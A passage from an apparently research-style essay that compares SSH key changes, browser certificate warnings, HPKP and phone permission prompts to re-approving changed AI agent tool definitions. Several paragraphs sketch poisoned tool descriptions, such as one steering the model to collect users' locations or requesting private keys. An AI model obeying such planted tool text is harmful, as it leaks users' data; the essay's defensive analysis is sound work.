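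At least one developer, Dave Mitchell, checked first. He knew that deleting the record would "fix" the problem, but he asked on the Perl developers' mailing list whether GitHub had really changed its key or whether this was an attack. Peter Mottram (2023) replied the same day with a link to the announcement. This is only one case, but Gutmann's method would have missed this kind of check because Mitchell asked fellow developers and not a help desk.

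The replacement also broke unattended automated jobs. GitHub warned that some users of its automation service might see failed runs until it updated the component that downloads code. Users who had pinned that component to one exact version had to update it themselves. An agent that runs overnight would be in a similar position if one of its tools changed and the client held the tool for approval.

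Anyone who had copied GitHub's exposed key could have posed as GitHub, without triggering a warning, to clients that still trusted that key. Those same clients displayed a warning when they connected to the genuine server with its new, safe key. Comparison with a stored record can show only that something has changed, and sometimes the old version is the dangerous one. A supplier who corrects an unsafe tool description would trigger the same prompt as an attacker who inserts one.

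### Browser warnings that most people heeded

The evidence on certificate warnings is far better because browser makers can count what users do. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data, most of them in May and June 2013. They measured the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

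| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing fake | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time. They heeded the malware and phishing warnings most, and those warnings were almost always right. Certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by a badly configured site. This is consistent with the sceptics' view that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. However, users clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings about twice as often as the other browser's, even though both covered the same kinds of fault.

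Part of that gap arose because Firefox normally remembered an exception, while Chrome asked again at every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user who avoids one faulty site and visits another nine times has a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also let nobody bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The warning's appearance mattered too. When Google's researchers briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, 44% heeded it, up from about 30% in the earlier study.

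Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer, the most common kind, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They also decided faster on the common kind. Akhawe and Felt see signs of fatigue in this, but they also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an unknown issuer has usually triggered the warning all along. If surprise explains the lower rate, that is mildly encouraging for re-approval, since a changed tool definition also interrupts something that used to work.

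Other results are less encouraging. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is too little time to read a revised tool description. Almost nobody opened the links to further details. Technical skill didn't seem to help. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident or more curious. Many users of coding agents presumably resemble them.

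The study also suggests that people click through more warnings in a laboratory than in ordinary use. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older Firefox certificate warning, and 46% said afterwards that they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task. The field rate for Firefox was 33%. In another experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. These results are a further reason to think that developers on their own machines would refuse more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did in the laboratory, but they don't show how many more.

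### Safer choices without better understanding

Google's researchers then tried to improve Chrome's warning so that users would understand the threat or, failing that, stay away from the site (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). They removed technical terms, shortened the text, and lowered its reading level from roughly eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the risky one behind a link marked "Advanced". They called this "opinionated design" because the layout shows users which choice is recommended even if they don't read the text.

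The new text in Chrome's certificate warning largely failed to help people understand it. In surveys with 7,537 responses, the new wording made the source of the threat slightly clearer, but overall comprehension was low for it and for every other browser's warning. The new layout was more successful, and the share of certificate warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62% after Google released the new warning in Chrome 37.

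Extra steps seem to deter people less than one might expect. Akhawe and Felt found that about 85% of Firefox users who had clicked through to the last of three steps completed it, and concluded that people usually decide once and then carry on. Felt and colleagues estimated the gain from hiding or delaying the risky choice at 2% to 15%, depending on the obstacle. A wrapper that sends people to a separate terminal to approve a tool may therefore do less than hoped to make them think.

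A client could borrow the design and make "Keep the approved version" the bright button. More people would then refuse malicious changes, but they would also refuse more harmless ones, since the layout influences people whether or not they understand the change. Someone who refuses in a browser usually loses access to one page. Someone who refuses a change to an agent tool loses as little only if the client has a frozen snapshot that still works.

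Certificate warnings have also flagged real attacks, which partly answers Herley's 2009 remark that they had never saved anyone from harm. Felt and colleagues cite an alleged attack by Syria's telecommunications ministry on Facebook users, and attacks on people in China visiting Google and GitHub. Browsers warned users in each case, but it isn't known how many turned back.

Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they heeded or ignored a warning at the moment they met it. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the context. Contrary to older research, the study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation. The researchers expect further progress to come from clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings, so a client that only showed fewer prompts might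 leave much of the problem unsolved.

More recent figures measure how often people see warnings, not how they respond. In a trial of a setting that warns users before Chrome opens a public site without encryption, Google (2025) found that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google considered this low enough to go ahead with its plan to turn the setting on for everyone. By that standard, the 22 prompts a week in the worked example would be high, and even grouping them by release might not reduce the number enough.

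Browser makers also try not to repeat a question users have already answered. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) tested six rules for how long a browser should remember a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. If the alarm is false, asking again protects nobody and makes users trust the browser's warnings less, but if the browser remembers the decision forever, one mistake becomes permanent. Trail of Bits' wrapper also risks making a mistake permanent, because it would not ask again if a supplier returned to an old approved description with a known fault.

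### How SSH avoids asking

SSH's developers have mostly tried to ask users fewer questions rather than get better answers from them. An organisation can set up an authority that signs each server's host key. Clients that trust the authority accept any key it has signed, so an administrator can replace a key without users noticing. Host certificates mostly suit single organisations, because somebody first has to install the authority's key on every user's device and sign every server's key. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, has supported them for years. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft from June, is part of an effort to make the format an internet standard.

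Administrators can instead publish a server's fingerprints in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, where the client can look them up. The client can then skip asking the user, but only if the DNS record is signed, because an attacker could forge an unsigned one. The client also checks DNS only if the user turns that option on. APNIC's post reports that only about one domain in 10,000 published fingerprints in 2022, and fewer than half of those records were secured.

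Hennig, Neef and Mayer, in *Fix it*, found much the same among German domains. Of 3,267 addresses that published fingerprints and had a reachable SSH server, half were set up insecurely. In 437 cases the published fingerprint didn't match the server's key, and in 1,201 the signature was missing. The researchers notified 518 domain owners, and 27% fixed the problem. Proposals to publish digests of tool definitions would depend on similar upkeep by suppliers, who would have to update the digest whenever they reworded a tool.

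The remedy that asks least of users has the old key vouch for the new one. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, described it in *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+* (2015), and Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, sets out the current version:

1. The user connects to a server whose key the client already trusts, and logs in.
2. The server sends a list of all its host keys, including any it plans to use later.
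3. The client asks the server to prove that it holds the private half of each unfamiliar key, by signing data that is unique to this connection.
4. If the signatures are valid, the client stores the new keys.
5. After a few weeks or months, the operator retires the old key. Clients that connected in the meantime already know the new one and raise no alarm.

Without such a procedure, Miller writes, a changed key is "effectively indistinguishable from an on-path adversary hijacking the connection". OpenSSH turned the feature on by default in 2020. When a user objected that an old, possibly weak key shouldn't be used to authenticate a better one, Miller replied that this was no worse than continuing to use the old key (*UpdateHostkeys now enabled by default*, 2020).

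Miller acknowledges that the procedure has limits. If the client learned its first key from an attacker, the later keys are no more trustworthy. The procedure also works poorly when a key changes suddenly, because users need a chance to connect while both keys are in use. GitHub had no such period in 2023 because it could no longer trust the old key, which would have authenticated the new one.

In *Future deprecation of ssh-rsa* (2020), Miller calls the lack of a graceful way to change keys a serious omission from the SSH standards, because it led operators to keep weak keys longer than they should have. Defenders of re-approval seldom consider that it can affect tool suppliers in a similar way. If each improvement to a tool description blocks the tool for thousands of users, some suppliers will put off improvements, including corrections to wording that misleads the model.

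### What carries over to tool definitions

A user can only guess whether an SSH fingerprint is correct without an outside source to check it against, but someone reading a tool description can at least refuse a blatant request for private login keys. Some users who skipped the fingerprint check may have had no such source, so their neglect is weaker evidence about tool definitions than it first appears.

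Most changes to a tool's description would be harder to judge. Suppose the new text of get_weather tells the model to call a second tool, get_location, before every forecast. The supplier may have added this to improve the results, or an attacker may have added it to collect users' locations. Even after reading every word, the user would still need somebody outside the connection to confirm that the supplier meant to make the change, as Mitchell did with GitHub's key.

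SSH's remedies confirm only that a new key belongs to the same owner. That is enough for SSH because a host key only identifies the server. A tool description also steers the model, and a genuine supplier can write a harmful one, so the signatures proposed in ETDI can't show that a description is safe.

Suppliers could at least make it easier to check whether a change was intended by announcing it on a website that the tool server doesn't control. The announcement would show the old and new wording side by side. An attacker who had bought a lapsed server address would have trouble faking the announcement, but one who had taken over the maintainer's accounts might be able to publish a fake one.

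## Why browsers abandoned HTTP public key pinning

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let website operators pin their sites' keys in visitors' browsers. If a browser later received an unfamiliar key, it refused to connect and gave the user no option to continue. HPKP became an internet standard in April 2015, and in October 2017 one of its authors proposed removing it from Chrome. Browsers never asked users to approve a new key, so careless clicking can't explain the failure.

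HPKP addressed a weakness in website certificates. A browser accepts a certificate if it comes from a certificate authority the browser trusts. Certificate authorities are organisations that check who controls a site and vouch for its public key. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site, so an attacker who breaks into one can impersonate sites that have never used that authority.

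### What Chrome's built-in pins caught in 2011

In June 2011, an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July began issuing false certificates (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012, *Black Tulip*). DigiNotar noticed some of them on 19 July, revoked the ones it found, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites, which attackers then used to impersonate Google to people in Iran.

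Google had already built pins into Chrome that limited which authorities' certificates it would accept for Gmail. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site with a warning. Others reported the same thing, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Hoogstraaten and colleagues linked the attack to 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian, a count that gives only a rough idea of how many people were affected. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

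The pin stopped the connection without relying on the user's judgement, and one user's public question then exposed the attack. Defenders of re-approval hope that a careful reader would expose a poisoned tool definition in the same way. But the warning came more than three weeks after use of the certificate began rising quickly on 4 August, according to the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). Chrome's pins also protected only Chrome users, and Iranian readers complained in the comments on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that US sanctions prevented them from downloading the browser.

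Another commenter used a Firefox extension that warned whenever a site's certificate changed. For weeks it had produced many warnings about Google's sites, which the commenter attributed to differences between Google's servers. That explanation may well have been right. The extension could detect only that a certificate had changed, while Chrome had information from Google about which authorities were legitimate. Like the extension, a client that pins tool definitions can usually detect only that a definition has changed.

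Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) also credits Chrome's pins with helping to expose a certificate that another authority, TURKTRUST, had issued by mistake in 2012.

### How HPKP worked

Maintaining built-in pins was a slow manual process that could not cover the whole web, according to Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016). Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, therefore designed a way for any site to set its own. The site added a header, a line of information that a server sends along with a web page. With the hashes cut short, it looked like this:

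`Public-Key-Pins: max-age=2592000; pin-sha256="E9CZ…"; pin-sha256="LPJN…"`

The first value is the pin's lifetime in seconds, here 30 days. The others are hashes of public keys. Optional settings extended the pins to the site's subdomains or gave an address where browsers could report mismatches.

A browser that supported HPKP went through these steps:

1. On the first visit, it checked the site's certificate in the ordinary way.
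2. It stored the pins if at least one matched a key in the site's chain of certificates, which runs from the site's own certificate up to the authority's. At least one other pin had to match nothing in the chain. This was the backup pin, for a spare key that the operator kept offline.
3. On later visits, it hashed every key in the chain and compared the results with the stored pins.
4. If any of them matched, it connected, replaced its stored pins with those in the latest header, and restarted the lifetime.
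5. If none matched, it ended the connection.

Evans and colleagues required browsers to treat a mismatch as a "non-recoverable error", so users could not click through it. But they advised browser makers to let users clear stored pins. Where a browser offered this, a determined user could get past a mismatch by deleting the old record, much as SSH users do. Browsers could also skip the check for certificates from an authority the user had added, such as an employer's.

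HPKP had a report-only mode, in which the browser reported a mismatch to the site's operator but connected anyway. Evans and colleagues recommended that operators start with this mode, then enforce pins with a lifetime of minutes or hours and gradually lengthen it.

### How Smashing Magazine locked out its readers

Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers, had set its pins to last a year. In October 2016, the magazine replaced its expiring certificate with one that used a new key. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* includes the headers from before and after the change.

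The old header listed three keys, here called A, B and C. The new certificate used a new key, D, and the new header listed D, B and C. A returning reader's browser still had A, B and C stored, found none of them in the site's new chain, and refused to connect. Correcting the header did not help, because a browser accepts new pins only over a connection that has passed the check against the old ones. The magazine could not go back to its old certificate because it had expired. Most visitors could not reach the site between 21 and 25 October.

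The magazine restored access by getting a new certificate for one of its old keys. According to The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree*, it was lucky that its web host had kept a copy of the key. If the magazine had lost all three old keys, a reader who last visited on 20 October 2016 might have been unable to return until 20 October 2017, unless the browser capped the lifetime of pins. Evans and colleagues suggested a cap of about 60 days. New readers could still have visited the site, because their browsers had no pins to check.

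To change keys safely, an operator had to switch to a key it had already pinned, or add the new key to the header one full pin lifetime before using it. Smashing Magazine would have had to choose its next key a year ahead.

Biilmann, who runs the web hosting company Netlify, concluded that pinning was never worth it for a site that mainly publishes articles, because going offline was a much greater threat than a sophisticated impersonation. Such attacks were rare, but any certificate renewal could take a pinned site offline. This reasoning applies to site operators much the same argument that Herley makes about users.

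### Why so few sites used it

Operators also had trouble deciding which keys to pin. A site that pinned only its own keys was protected against a compromised certificate authority, but if it lost those keys, returning visitors could be locked out for months. Pinning an authority's key instead made the site's certificate easier to replace. But the authority might switch keys without notice, and an attacker who deceived that authority could still impersonate the site.

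Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* describes how popular sites used pinning. The image library Pixabay pinned its own keys for a year. GitHub pinned the keys of two certificate authorities for only five minutes, so a mistake would do little harm, but the pin would also give almost no protection.

Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* reports that in March 2016 fewer than 4,100 certificates, or 0.09% of those in its survey, were used with HPKP headers. About a third of the sites that set the header did so incorrectly. The most common mistake was leaving out the backup pin, and one site named a hash algorithm that doesn't exist. Browsers ignored these faulty headers, so nobody lost access, but the operators may have wrongly believed they were protected. Kranch and Bonneau, in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air*, also found that many developers did not fully understand pinning.

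HPKP was still new at that point, and Internet Explorer, Edge and Safari did not support it. Many operators had probably never heard of it, so low adoption after a year or two doesn't prove that operators had weighed the risks and decided against it.

### The proposal to remove it from Chrome

Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed that Chrome drop HPKP first and the browser's built-in pins later. Palmer cited the security researcher Scott Helme, who in August 2016 found HPKP on 375 of the million most popular websites and the report-only version on 76.

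Palmer's main reason was that site operators could not choose pins reliably. Browser and operating system makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and the authorities decide which of their own keys to use. Site operators control neither decision, so the same pins could work on one device and fail on another. A wrong choice could make the site unusable.

Hostile pinning was another risk. An attacker who briefly took over a site, even one that had never used HPKP, could pin their own keys in visitors' browsers. Those browsers would then reject the real site after its owner had recovered it. Palmer knew of no confirmed or rumoured case. Helme, who had promoted HPKP for years before giving up on it, had not seen one either, but knew of many sites that had locked out their own visitors.

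Finally, Palmer warned that spurious errors could cause "error fatigue" instead of making users safer, but offered no measurements of this. Users could not click through an HPKP error, so the fatigue would have had to appear in other ways, such as switching browsers or taking later warnings less seriously.

Several people in the discussion thought Chrome was giving up too soon. One, jbash, expected a measure like this to need 10 or 15 years to catch on. Another, who managed dozens of websites or more, had planned to test HPKP for at least a year before trying it on a customer's site. Ryan Lester, whose company Cyph relied on HPKP, argued that it was meant only for the few sites with an unusual need for confidentiality. Lester suggested keeping it for operators who had confirmed to their certificate authority that they understood the risks. Palmer replied that this would not make pins more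 reliable, because browser makers and certificate authorities would still make their decisions separately.

Palmer saw strict enforcement as both HPKP's strength and its weakness, and thought its low adoption showed that people didn't want to disable their own sites. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple wrote that Safari would not support the header because it was "too much of a footgun". Safari did support built-in pins, which Apple could correct without the site's involvement.

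Chrome's developers planned to remove key pinning in version 67 but removed it in version 72. In *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*, Medley attributed the removal to low adoption, the risk of locking out visitors, and hostile pinning.

### Certificate Transparency as the replacement

Palmer recommended that site operators turn to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates authorities issue. It works roughly like this:

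1. Someone, usually the authority, submits a new certificate to the logs, and each log returns a signed receipt.
2. The site presents the receipts along with its certificate.
3. The browser refuses a certificate that lacks them.
4. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner never requested, and asks the authority to revoke them.

Site operators no longer set pins, so they can't lock out visitors by choosing the wrong one. Ryan Sleevi, who also co-wrote the HPKP standard, said that from April 2018 Chrome would require all new certificates to be logged. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in November 2025, still lists logging among the checks Chrome applies to certificates from the authorities it trusts by default.

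Critics in Palmer's thread objected that the logs reveal a false certificate but don't prevent its use. A browser accepts such a certificate if it is in the logs, and the attack can continue until the site's owner notices, contacts the certificate authority, and browsers learn of the revocation. Jbash added that logging might work for Google, but nobody would check the logs for a small site. Sleevi replied that the logs had already exposed both malicious and careless issuing of certificates, and that they should not be judged by whether they block connections.

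If browsers had required certificates to be logged in 2011, they would have rejected the false Google certificate in the DigiNotar case unless it appeared in the logs. If it had been logged, Google could have found it in July, before the attack reached most of its victims. Certificate Transparency keeps the detection that pinning provided, but it does not block a false certificate that has been logged. It also relies on the site's owner, who knows whether the certificate is genuine, rather than on a visitor who can only guess.

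A public log of tool definitions could offer some of the same protection, provided clients refused any definition missing from it. An honest supplier could spot a definition that an intruder had published in its name, and researchers could notice a server that sent different text to selected users. But the comparison with website certificates fails if the supplier itself turns malicious. A website's owner can object to what a dishonest authority has done, but a dishonest tool supplier is very unlikely to report its own definition, so someone else would have to read the log.

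### Where pinning stands in 2026

Chrome kept its built-in pins after dropping HPKP. *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation* (Stark, 2022) describes a short list of pinned sites. Chrome stops enforcing the list once it is more than ten weeks old, so a bad pin can't block a site forever. Google can also send a corrected list without waiting for the next browser release.

Some programs still pin the certificates of the online services they connect to, and several of those services now advise against it. Stripe's *Avoiding disruption from ongoing TLS certificate changes* warns that pinning can cause unexpected outages and strongly recommends against pinning any certificate. Twilio (2026) also advises against pinning, and Microsoft recommends that customers of its cloud service weigh the drawbacks and stop.

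Pinning is becoming harder to maintain because certificates now expire sooner. In March 2026 the longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200, and it will fall to 47 days by 2029, according to DigiCert. A site that now renews its certificate about twice a year will then have to renew it about eight times. A program that pins the whole certificate breaks at every renewal unless someone updates the pin first. Pinning the key, as HPKP did, avoids this only if the operator keeps the same key. According to Cloudflare's *Avoiding downtime*, anyone who still pins has to follow these changes closely so that a routine renewal doesn't cause an outage.

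Meanwhile, browser makers are extending their use of public logs. Google (2026) plans to introduce a new kind of certificate, similar in design to Certificate Transparency, with help from the companies that already run its logs.

### Who sets the pin and who can repair it

HPKP provides little evidence about whether people would click through a prompt about a changed tool, but better evidence about failing closed, which means refusing to proceed when a check fails. Smashing Magazine's renewal was an ordinary, benign change, yet it did the kind of damage an attacker might have hoped to do. Neither Palmer nor Helme mentions an attack that HPKP headers stopped.

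How far this applies to agent tools depends on who sets the pin, who suffers when a harmless change breaks it, and who can fix it.

| | HPKP | Chrome's built-in pins | Trail of Bits' wrapper | ChatGPT's frozen snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pin | The site's operator | The browser maker, with the site's agreement | The user | An administrator |
| Who suffers the outage | Returning visitors and the site | Visitors and the site | The user | Employees, if the old definition stops working |
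| Who can repair it | The operator, with a key that is already pinned | The browser maker, with an update | The user, by approving the change | An administrator, by publishing the update |

A site operator who set an HPKP header risked locking visitors out of the site, and could avoid that risk by not setting one. A tool supplier doesn't have that choice, because users or the makers of their clients decide whether to pin tool definitions. If a supplier rewords a definition and the change interrupts the tool, the supplier can't fix the problem from its side.

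Repair is much easier with agent tools than it was with HPKP. A site operator could not send a correction to a browser that refused to connect, but a user of the wrapper can restore a tool in a minute or two by approving its new definition. A careless user can let an attack through the same way. HPKP had no approval step, which ruled out careless approvals but also made its outages last so long. A client maker who removes the approval button to prevent careless clicks would bring back those long outages.

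Strict pinning would probably cause more trouble for tools than it did for websites, because tool definitions change more often than websites' keys do. A site might change its key once a year, when it renewed its certificate. In Ameur and colleagues' pilot, the popular third-party servers averaged more than eight changed tools per release. A client that refused every change and gave users no way to accept it would soon leave users of those servers with few working tools. Keeping a frozen snapshot of the old definitions reduces the damage while those definitions still work.

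Makers of agent programs could also copy the way Google maintains Chrome's pins. They could keep a list of approved definitions for popular servers and send corrections to all users at once, so that one reviewer's decision would repair a tool for everyone. They should not copy the ten-week expiry. When Chrome stops enforcing an old pin, it still checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate. Most agent programs have no such second check, so an attacker could change a definition and wait for the pin to expire.

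## What repeated permission prompts do to decisions on phones

Phones frequently prompt users for decisions, whereas HPKP gave visitors nothing to decide. Several research groups have followed phone users for weeks to see how they respond.

An app needs permission to use a phone's location, microphone or contacts. Before version 6.0, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and users could only accept them all or do without the app. Newer versions of Android, like iPhones, ask when the app first tries to use the data and then normally apply the same answer to later requests.

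Users can still see more than one prompt about the same app or the same kind of risk, for three reasons:

- The phone repeats a request or shows the same kind of warning again.
- The phone reminds the user that an app is using a permission it already has.
- An update asks for more than the user approved, so the phone or browser asks for renewed consent.

Renewed consent is the closest match to re-approving a changed tool definition, but the careful measurements are of repeated requests and reminders. The evidence on updates comes mostly from platform rules and developers' complaints.

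### How often people refuse a request

*Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) studied 157 Android users in the United States. For six weeks, an app on their own phones logged their permission decisions and often asked for their reasons right afterwards. They refused 16% of requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days and found almost the same refusal rate, 16.7% of about 36,000 decisions.

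That is more than five times the 3% refusal rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. The difference doesn't show that phone users are better at spotting danger, because most phone prompts have no single correct answer. For example, denying a weather app location access may protect something one person cares about but only deprive another of the local forecast.

The reasons people gave for refusing permissions suggest that many of them do think about the request. Bonné and colleagues' participants could choose several reasons for each refusal. They said the app shouldn't need the permission in 41% of the refusals they explained, that they expected the app to work without it in 40%, and that they could grant it later in 40%. They said they just wanted the screen to go away in only 13%. People may be reluctant to admit that, and participants who know they may be asked why could decide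 more carefully than usual.

Participants in Cao and colleagues' study refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones (26.9% against 12.2%). This fits Akhawe and Felt's suggestion that surprise makes people heed a warning, but participants still granted nearly three-quarters of the unexpected requests.

Some people who approve permission requests have doubts. Participants in Bonné and colleagues' six-week study were uncomfortable with about 10% of their approvals immediately after giving them. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants how they would feel about apps having certain kinds of data, without mentioning that apps on their phones already had access to it. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of these cases.

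### Whether the first answer still holds

A permission can be reasonable when an app first asks for it and unwelcome later. For example, a user may share their location to find a restaurant but not want the app to track them overnight.

Wijesekera's first field study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), tested whether phones could ask the user about every permission request. For a week, 36 people used phones that logged each request. Apps asked for sensitive things such as location or text messages 213 times an hour, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often to prompt the user each time. The participants then looked at screenshots from the moments when apps had made requests, and said they would have blocked 35% of those requests. They said they would have blocked 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was not.

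In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how well a person's first answer predicts later ones. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked the user whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The typical participant's first answer about an app and a permission matched their later answers about the same pair 85% of the time.

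That figure combines two groups. About half the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, and their first answers matched later ones 93% of the time, partly because the researchers defined the group by its uniform answers. The rest took the situation into account, and their first answers matched later ones 64% of the time.

If people divide in a similar way over tool definitions, a client would learn little by prompting the first group again, because they would probably give their usual answer whatever had changed. People in the second group might change their minds, but only if the prompt gave them relevant information. More prompts alone didn't help much in this study. Also prompting people again when an app moved into or out of view would have raised the number of prompts per person from about 12 to 16 without improving the match.

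The participants wanted to deny 60% of the requests they were asked about, nearly four times the refusal rate that Bonné and colleagues recorded. The difference may be partly due to the requests, since over half concerned nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a user's location. Participants could also refuse without losing a feature, because the phone told them that the app had already received the data. Experiments on re-approval could overstate how often people refuse changes if participants don't need the tool.

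### Three weeks of permission warnings

The best evidence on repetition comes from a field experiment with 102 students at a US university. The researchers built an app store and told the students it belonged to someone else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed three apps on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app supposedly requested.

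Unlike most research on phone permissions, this experiment had correct answers. The instructions listed four permissions that no app should have:

- charging purchases to the user's credit card
- deleting photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling browsing data.

Students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started. The instructions also warned them that they might not get their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

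At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission, but by the end of the three weeks they rejected 64%. Each student had seen about 71 warnings, fewer than five a day.

The researchers also tested whether a warning holds people's attention better when its appearance keeps changing. Some students always saw the same design. For the others, the store varied the warning's look, sometimes with animation, and introduced new variations every four days. Both groups started at 87%, but the rate fell to 55% with the fixed design and to 76% with the changing one. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a forbidden permission by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one.

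This is stronger evidence of habituation than Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands, because the researchers followed the same students throughout. They acknowledge that students may instead have concluded that the warnings were false alarms, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a forbidden app. That alone can't explain the whole decline, because nothing bad happened to the students with the changing design either, and they stayed more careful.

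This result counts against frequent re-approval prompts. More than a third of the warnings in the experiment listed a forbidden permission, and participants' attention still faded. The user in the earlier worked example, who gets 22 prompts a week, would see 71 in just over three weeks and might not encounter any attacks. With one prompt per release, the user would take about five months to see that many. Longer gaps between prompts may also help, because the odds of rejecting a forbidden permission roughly doubled after a break of at least a day. That estimate is imprecise.

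The students' high starting rate is more encouraging. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and the students probably did better partly because they knew exactly what to look for. A client could similarly tell users that no tool definition should ask for private keys. But if the client's maker can write down what is forbidden, a program can check for much of it without becoming less accurate over time. People would then have to judge only the changes that no list covers, and the experiment didn't test how well they do that.

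A client could also vary the design of its prompts. This might slow the decline, but users who are used to changing designs may find it harder to recognise a fake prompt.

### Reminders about permissions already granted

A reminder can tell users something they didn't know when they first gave permission. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested such reminders on 23 people using their own Android phones. For the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second week, they gave participants a permission manager, a screen for withdrawing individual permissions. For the last eight days, they also sent one reminder a day, with the number of times apps had used a certain kind of data and the names of three of those apps.

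Even without reminders, 15 people used the permission manager to withdraw 272 permissions, but their interest faded within days. After the reminders began, 16 people withdrew another 122 permissions, 95 of them in direct response to a reminder. In interviews, participants said the numbers in the reminders had caught their attention. One removed a weather app after discovering that it had checked their location thousands of times in a few days.

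The reminders quickly became less effective. Of 41 first reminders about a particular kind of data, 23 led the user to open the permission manager. Four days later, only 11 of the 41 second reminders did. The drop is consistent with habituation, but participants may also have already withdrawn the permissions they objected to. The second reminders also showed smaller numbers, because they covered only four days of activity while the first covered at least two weeks, and people responded more when the numbers were large.

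Timing also affected people's decisions. One participant was out running when a reminder covered the running app, and dismissed it at once. Another chose to keep sharing data because the reminder had arrived during work. A log that records only which button a person pressed would show the second choice as consent.

Apple introduced reminders on a much larger scale in iOS 13, released in September 2019. The phone regularly tells users that an app has been tracking their location in the background and lets them change the permission. Location Sciences, a firm that analyses location data for marketers, reported that background location data had fallen 68% since the release (MacRumors, *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working*, 2020). It also estimated that 80% of the people who installed iOS 13 in its first six weeks turned off all background tracking (iMore,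 *Background location alerts on iOS 13 are cutting the flow of data*).

These industry figures come from one company and don't isolate the effect of the reminders. iOS 13 also let users make an app ask for their location every time, and 9to5Mac attributes the fall to both changes together. Still, many people seem to have withdrawn a permission when the phone told them how an app was using it.

Others found the reminders irritating. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) describes users who repeatedly chose "always allow" but still saw the reminder every few days. These users had already decided, and the reminders gave them no new information.

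An agent program could use similar reminders, such as telling a user that a tool approved for weather forecasts had received their location 400 times that week. This would help with servers whose behaviour changes while their definitions stay the same. But the reminder would come after the data had left, so it could only limit further harm.

### Google Play's permission groups

According to Lifehacker's *Android’s Permissions May Allow Devs To Silently Add Privileges*, the Google Play store used to identify any new permissions in an update and ask users to authorise it before they could download it. Anyone who didn't would have kept the version they had, so the old store worked much like a frozen snapshot, except that the user decided whether to update.

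In June 2014 Google sorted permissions into groups. Once a user had approved one permission in a group, an update could add others from that group without asking. Help Net Security's *Automatic updating of Android apps becomes riskier* points out that an app with access to a phone's approximate location could start collecting its precise location without notifying the user. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner gave the example of a camera app that begins to use the microphone, which was in the same group as the camera. The Office advised people who disliked the change to turn off automatic updates.

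Google presented the groups as a way to simplify installation and help users make informed decisions. Many users disagreed, and Threatpost found Reddit threads full of words like "stupid" and "dangerous". The complaints show that some people valued the old prompts, but they don't show how many had read them or ever refused an update.

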